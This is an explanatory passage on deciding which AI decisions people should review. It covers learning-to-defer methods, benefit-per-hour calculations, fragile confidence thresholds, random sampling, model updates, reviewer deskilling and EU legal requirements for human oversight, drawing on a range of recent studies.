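Learning such a rule requires past cases with both the right answer and the expert's decision. With several experts, collecting their decisions can cost more than the rule saves. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reduces this cost by consulting at most one expert per training case. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) came close to the best achievable result with as few as 50 decisions from each expert, but the experts were simulated and the method depends on those few labels being accurate.

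An organisation that buys its AI usually can't retrain it, but it can still learn when to defer to people, as CoDoC does from scores and past decisions. A table of question types would be a reasonable start, since the router that Shi and colleagues trained learned little more than which types to send to people.

### Asking a person about part of a case

Some cases can be divided into parts that different judges can handle. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) studied this with 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They divided a review into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and whether the evidence supports the claims. An AI scored all ten, and a statistical model combined its scores with human judgments on a few aspects to predict each paper's average reviewer rating.

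Predictions from GPT-5-mini's scores alone were off by about 0.70 points on a ten-point scale. Human judgments on all ten aspects reduced the error to 0.481. The AI's scores plus human judgments on just three aspects did as well, at 0.475. The three aspects were evidence, originality and significance for every paper, so a fixed list worked as well as a rule that chose aspects paper by paper.

Choosing the aspects on which the AI and people were expected to disagree most did much worse. If an AI always scores clarity two points too high, the disagreement is large but a simple subtraction removes it, and asking a person adds nothing. Tan and colleagues instead value an aspect by

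β² × Var(*H* given *A*)

One factor is the variation in human judgments *H* that the AI's scores *A* can't predict. The other, β², reflects how strongly that variation affects the final rating. An aspect is worth a person's time only if both are large.

No reviewer took part in this test. Tan and colleagues used an AI to extract the "human" judgments from existing reviews, and the model had to predict the ratings in those same reviews. When they predicted other reviewers' ratings instead, three aspects still provided 89–95% of the improvement from all ten. The study measures agreement with past reviewers, so it can't show whether the decisions would be better.

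Developers face a similar question when they collect labels for training AI systems. They often ask labellers which of two replies is better and train a *reward model* to predict the answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) separates preferences that hardly anyone would dispute from subjective ones. It reports that different language models have strong biases as labellers, but that people without specialist knowledge can't judge some pairs. A developer could use AI with search tools for the factual pairs, specialists for the technical ones and ordinary users for matters of taste. A label matters only through its effect on the trained model, which the net gain on each pair doesn't quite measure, so the developer would have to train on different mixtures of human and AI labels and compare the results.

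### Spending 100 hours

Once an organisation has estimates for several classes, it can compare them by the benefit of an hour's review:

benefit per hour = cases per hour × net gain × cost of an error

In this invented example, reviewers have 100 hours and the cost of an ordinary error is 1.

| Class | Cases | Net gain | Minutes per case | Cost of an error | Benefit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
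| A | 1,000 | 2% | 5 | 1 | 0.24 |
| B | 200 | 10% | 15 | 1 | 0.40 |
| C | 50 | 5% | 30 | 20 | 2.00 |

Reviewers should do all of C, which takes 25 hours, then all of B, which takes 50. The remaining 25 hours are enough for 300 cases of A. The total benefit is 50 + 20 + 6 = 76. If the organisation ignored how serious each error was, it would do all of B and 600 cases of A. That would prevent 32 errors instead of 28.5, but the benefit would be only 32, because reviewers would catch none of the serious errors in C.

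Class C is the most valuable and the hardest to measure. With 50 cases, and exactly one side (human or AI) right on 20% of them, the estimated gain for C has a standard error of 6.3 points, which is larger than the estimate. Confirming a gain of 5 points would take about 630 cases, or more than a year if 50 arrive each month. Choosing C over B requires less precision, because C stays ahead as long as its net gain exceeds 1%. Until there is enough evidence, the organisation could have one person judge each case in C independently and call in a second only when the first disagrees with the AI.

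Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, use a similar formula for single answers. They multiply the chance that an answer is wrong by how easily a reviewer could correct it and how much the error matters, then divide by the time the review takes. Reviewing the highest-scoring answers first is a good approximation of the best selection, but if a few reviews take up much of the available time, a different combination may use it better.

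They tested the formula on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with time to review 144. Ranking the answers by risk alone filled almost the whole queue with wrong answers, but the available evidence was enough to correct only about 43 of them. Ranking by review value raised this to about 102. But it left unreviewed every answer that overstated the scope of a claim, and the errors that remained were more serious in total. The test used fixed rules to decide what was correctable, so actual reviewers might do better on the hard errors.

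All of these calculations assume that reviewers do the reviewing themselves. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. In their main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and each percentage point of success is worth 0.14 to the worker. For a worker who is bad at spotting the AI's errors, checking isn't worth the effort. Delegating loses that worker ten points of success, worth 1.4, so someone who values the effort saved at 1.3 does the task by hand and someone who values it at 1.5 delegates everything. This small difference between the workers loses the employer ten points of accuracy, though neither worker is careless or mistaken about the AI.

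Small differences in the ability to check can cause the same sudden switch. This result is theoretical, but it suggests that reviewers' incentives matter as much as which cases they review. If reviewers can privately consult an AI, their measured advantage may disappear even if the cases they receive stay the same.

### What a queue built on doubt leaves out

A router that relies on the AI's confidence also depends on how software calculates that confidence. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used GPT-4o to sort 1,200 questions put to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics. She tested eight set-ups that an organisation might reasonably choose, such as including or omitting examples in the instructions. Accuracy against human coding varied only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule that sent every answer with a confidence score below 0.99 to a person would have referred 0.9% of answers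 under one set-up and 41.0% under another.

Under the standard set-up, the score was useful. The rule referred 36% of the answers, and the AI was right on 83.6% of the rest, which implies that it was right on only about 45% of those referred. When the AI reasoned before answering, almost every score was close to 1, and the rule referred hardly anything. An organisation can therefore lose most of its human review through a technical change that leaves accuracy unchanged. This result doesn't show that reasoning makes an AI overconfident, because the software may have read the score before the AI had settled on its answer.

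*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) gives a starker example. A method for adjusting confidence scores lowered a model's highest score on a set of mathematics questions from 0.900015 to 0.899516. The threshold for accepting answers without review was 0.90, so the share accepted fell from 73% to zero. Before changing a model, its instructions or its scoring, an organisation should therefore run the new version on old cases and check whether it would send different ones to people.

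Even a well-chosen score can't reveal errors when the AI has no doubt about its answer. In Yorke's study, all eight set-ups agreed with each other but not with the human coders on the topic of 191 questions. Either side may be right about these, but a queue based on disagreement between the set-ups would never have included them. Lykouris and Weng's second queue for moderators can similarly miss errors on a type of post once the AI is sure about that type.

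Some review therefore has to be random. If 1% of the AI's confident answers are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. If reviewers find none, the error rate is probably below 1%. A 95% chance of finding an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases requires about 30,000 reviews, so an organisation that fears rare disasters should sample the dangerous cases more heavily. It can still estimate the overall error rate if it records each case's chance of selection. For example, if it checks 1% of ordinary cases and 10% of dangerous ones, it counts each error found among the ordinary cases as 100 errors and each one found among the dangerous cases as 10.

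The AI's judgments can reduce the number of human ratings such a sample needs. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, has an AI rate every item and people rate a random subset, then uses the differences between the AI and human ratings in that subset to correct the AI's average. Suppose 200 human ratings alone would give the precision needed, and the AI's ratings explain 70% of the variation in the human ones. With 2,000 AI ratings, 65 human ratings are enough. Each additional AI rating helps less, and the number of human ratings needed can never fall below 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60.

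Kim also recommends collecting more human ratings on items where the AI predicts people's ratings poorly. This reduced human work by up to 13% when the AI predicted people much better on some items than on others, but by only about 2% when the difference was moderate, so a plain random sample is a sensible start. Kim treats the human rating as correct by definition, so the method estimates what people would say on average and doesn't test whether they or the AI are right.

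### When the AI, the reviewers or the cases change

A new version of the AI can turn a net gain from human judgment into a net loss. Suppose that among 1,000 stored cases, only the people were right on 120 and only the AI was right on 80, a net gain of 4 points. If a new version corrects 60 of the AI's 120 errors and changes nothing else, the net gain becomes minus 2 points, and people should stop judging that class of cases. Because people made their judgments independently of the AI, the organisation can discover this by running the new version on the stored cases, without asking anyone to judge them again. It still needs some recent cases, because the subject matter changes and a developer may have trained the new version on the old ones.

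A new model may also send reviewers different cases, even if it is no more accurate than the old one. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) proposes designing the new model so that reviewers receive nearly the same cases as before. This makes sense where reviewers have specialised, but not if the new model judges some of those cases better than they do.

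Human accuracy can also change, sometimes because of the routing itself. If AI takes all the easy cases, reviewers spend the whole day on hard ones. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that this may tire radiologists and shift their sense of what a normal X-ray looks like. It suggests more frequent breaks, mixed lists and a random share of normal images. *Radiologist burnout* makes the same point about mammograms, where a steady supply of normal images lets radiologists recalibrate. These effects are plausible but unmeasured. The remedy would add little burden, however, because the random cases an organisation needs to check the AI would also vary the reviewers' work.

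*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found only one study that directly measured loss of skill. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI for spotting polyps. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those done without it in the three months after.

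The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is worrying, but the study compared two periods without random assignment, so differences in patients or season may explain part of it. The doctors had also been working with an AI, whereas a router leaves people to judge some cases alone. Reviewers under a router would keep practising on the classes of case assigned to them and might lose skill on the rest. That would matter if the AI failed and people had to take over every case, so an organisation that relies on reviewers as a backup should also give them some of those other cases and track their accuracy.

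### Review that the law requires

A strong objection to distributing human time by net gain is that a person refused a loan or accused of fraud may be entitled to have a human consider the case and answer for the decision, even if the AI makes fewer mistakes. The law may also require this. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to Yorke, Article 26(2) requires these overseers to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

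It is not always clear how much human work this involves. In *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, Norwegian researchers assume that AI can currently replace at most one of the two radiologists who read each mammogram, partly because they understand the Act to require human oversight of AI decisions in health care. But they add that the term needs a definition, and that the rules might later allow AI alone to read low-risk mammograms.

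Accuracy isn't the only reason for human review, so an organisation should set aside time for required reviews first and distribute the rest by benefit per hour. Tan and colleagues recommend something similar for aspects of a case that matter on principle. Their formula never chose ethics, because fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it, so they suggest that people always judge it. Adding ethics to the aspects people judged hardly changed the accuracy of the predictions.

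But a duty to review doesn't remove the need to measure what the review achieves. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so. A reviewer with ten seconds per case and no authority to overrule the AI won't satisfy the person affected, and arguably won't satisfy a law that requires competence and authority. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish correcting single decisions from monitoring a system over time and from enforcing rules. Where people are less accurate than the AI, they may protect the public better by hearing appeals, investigating patterns of error and stopping the system than by deciding every case again.

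Measuring also shows how much benefit is lost when the law requires human review. Suppose reviewers must spend 40 of the 100 hours on a class in which people and the AI are equally accurate. They can still do all of C, but only 140 cases of B and none of A, and the benefit falls from 76 to 64. Legislators and the public should decide whether giving the people in that class a human decision justifies losing those 12 units, and they can decide better if they know the figure.
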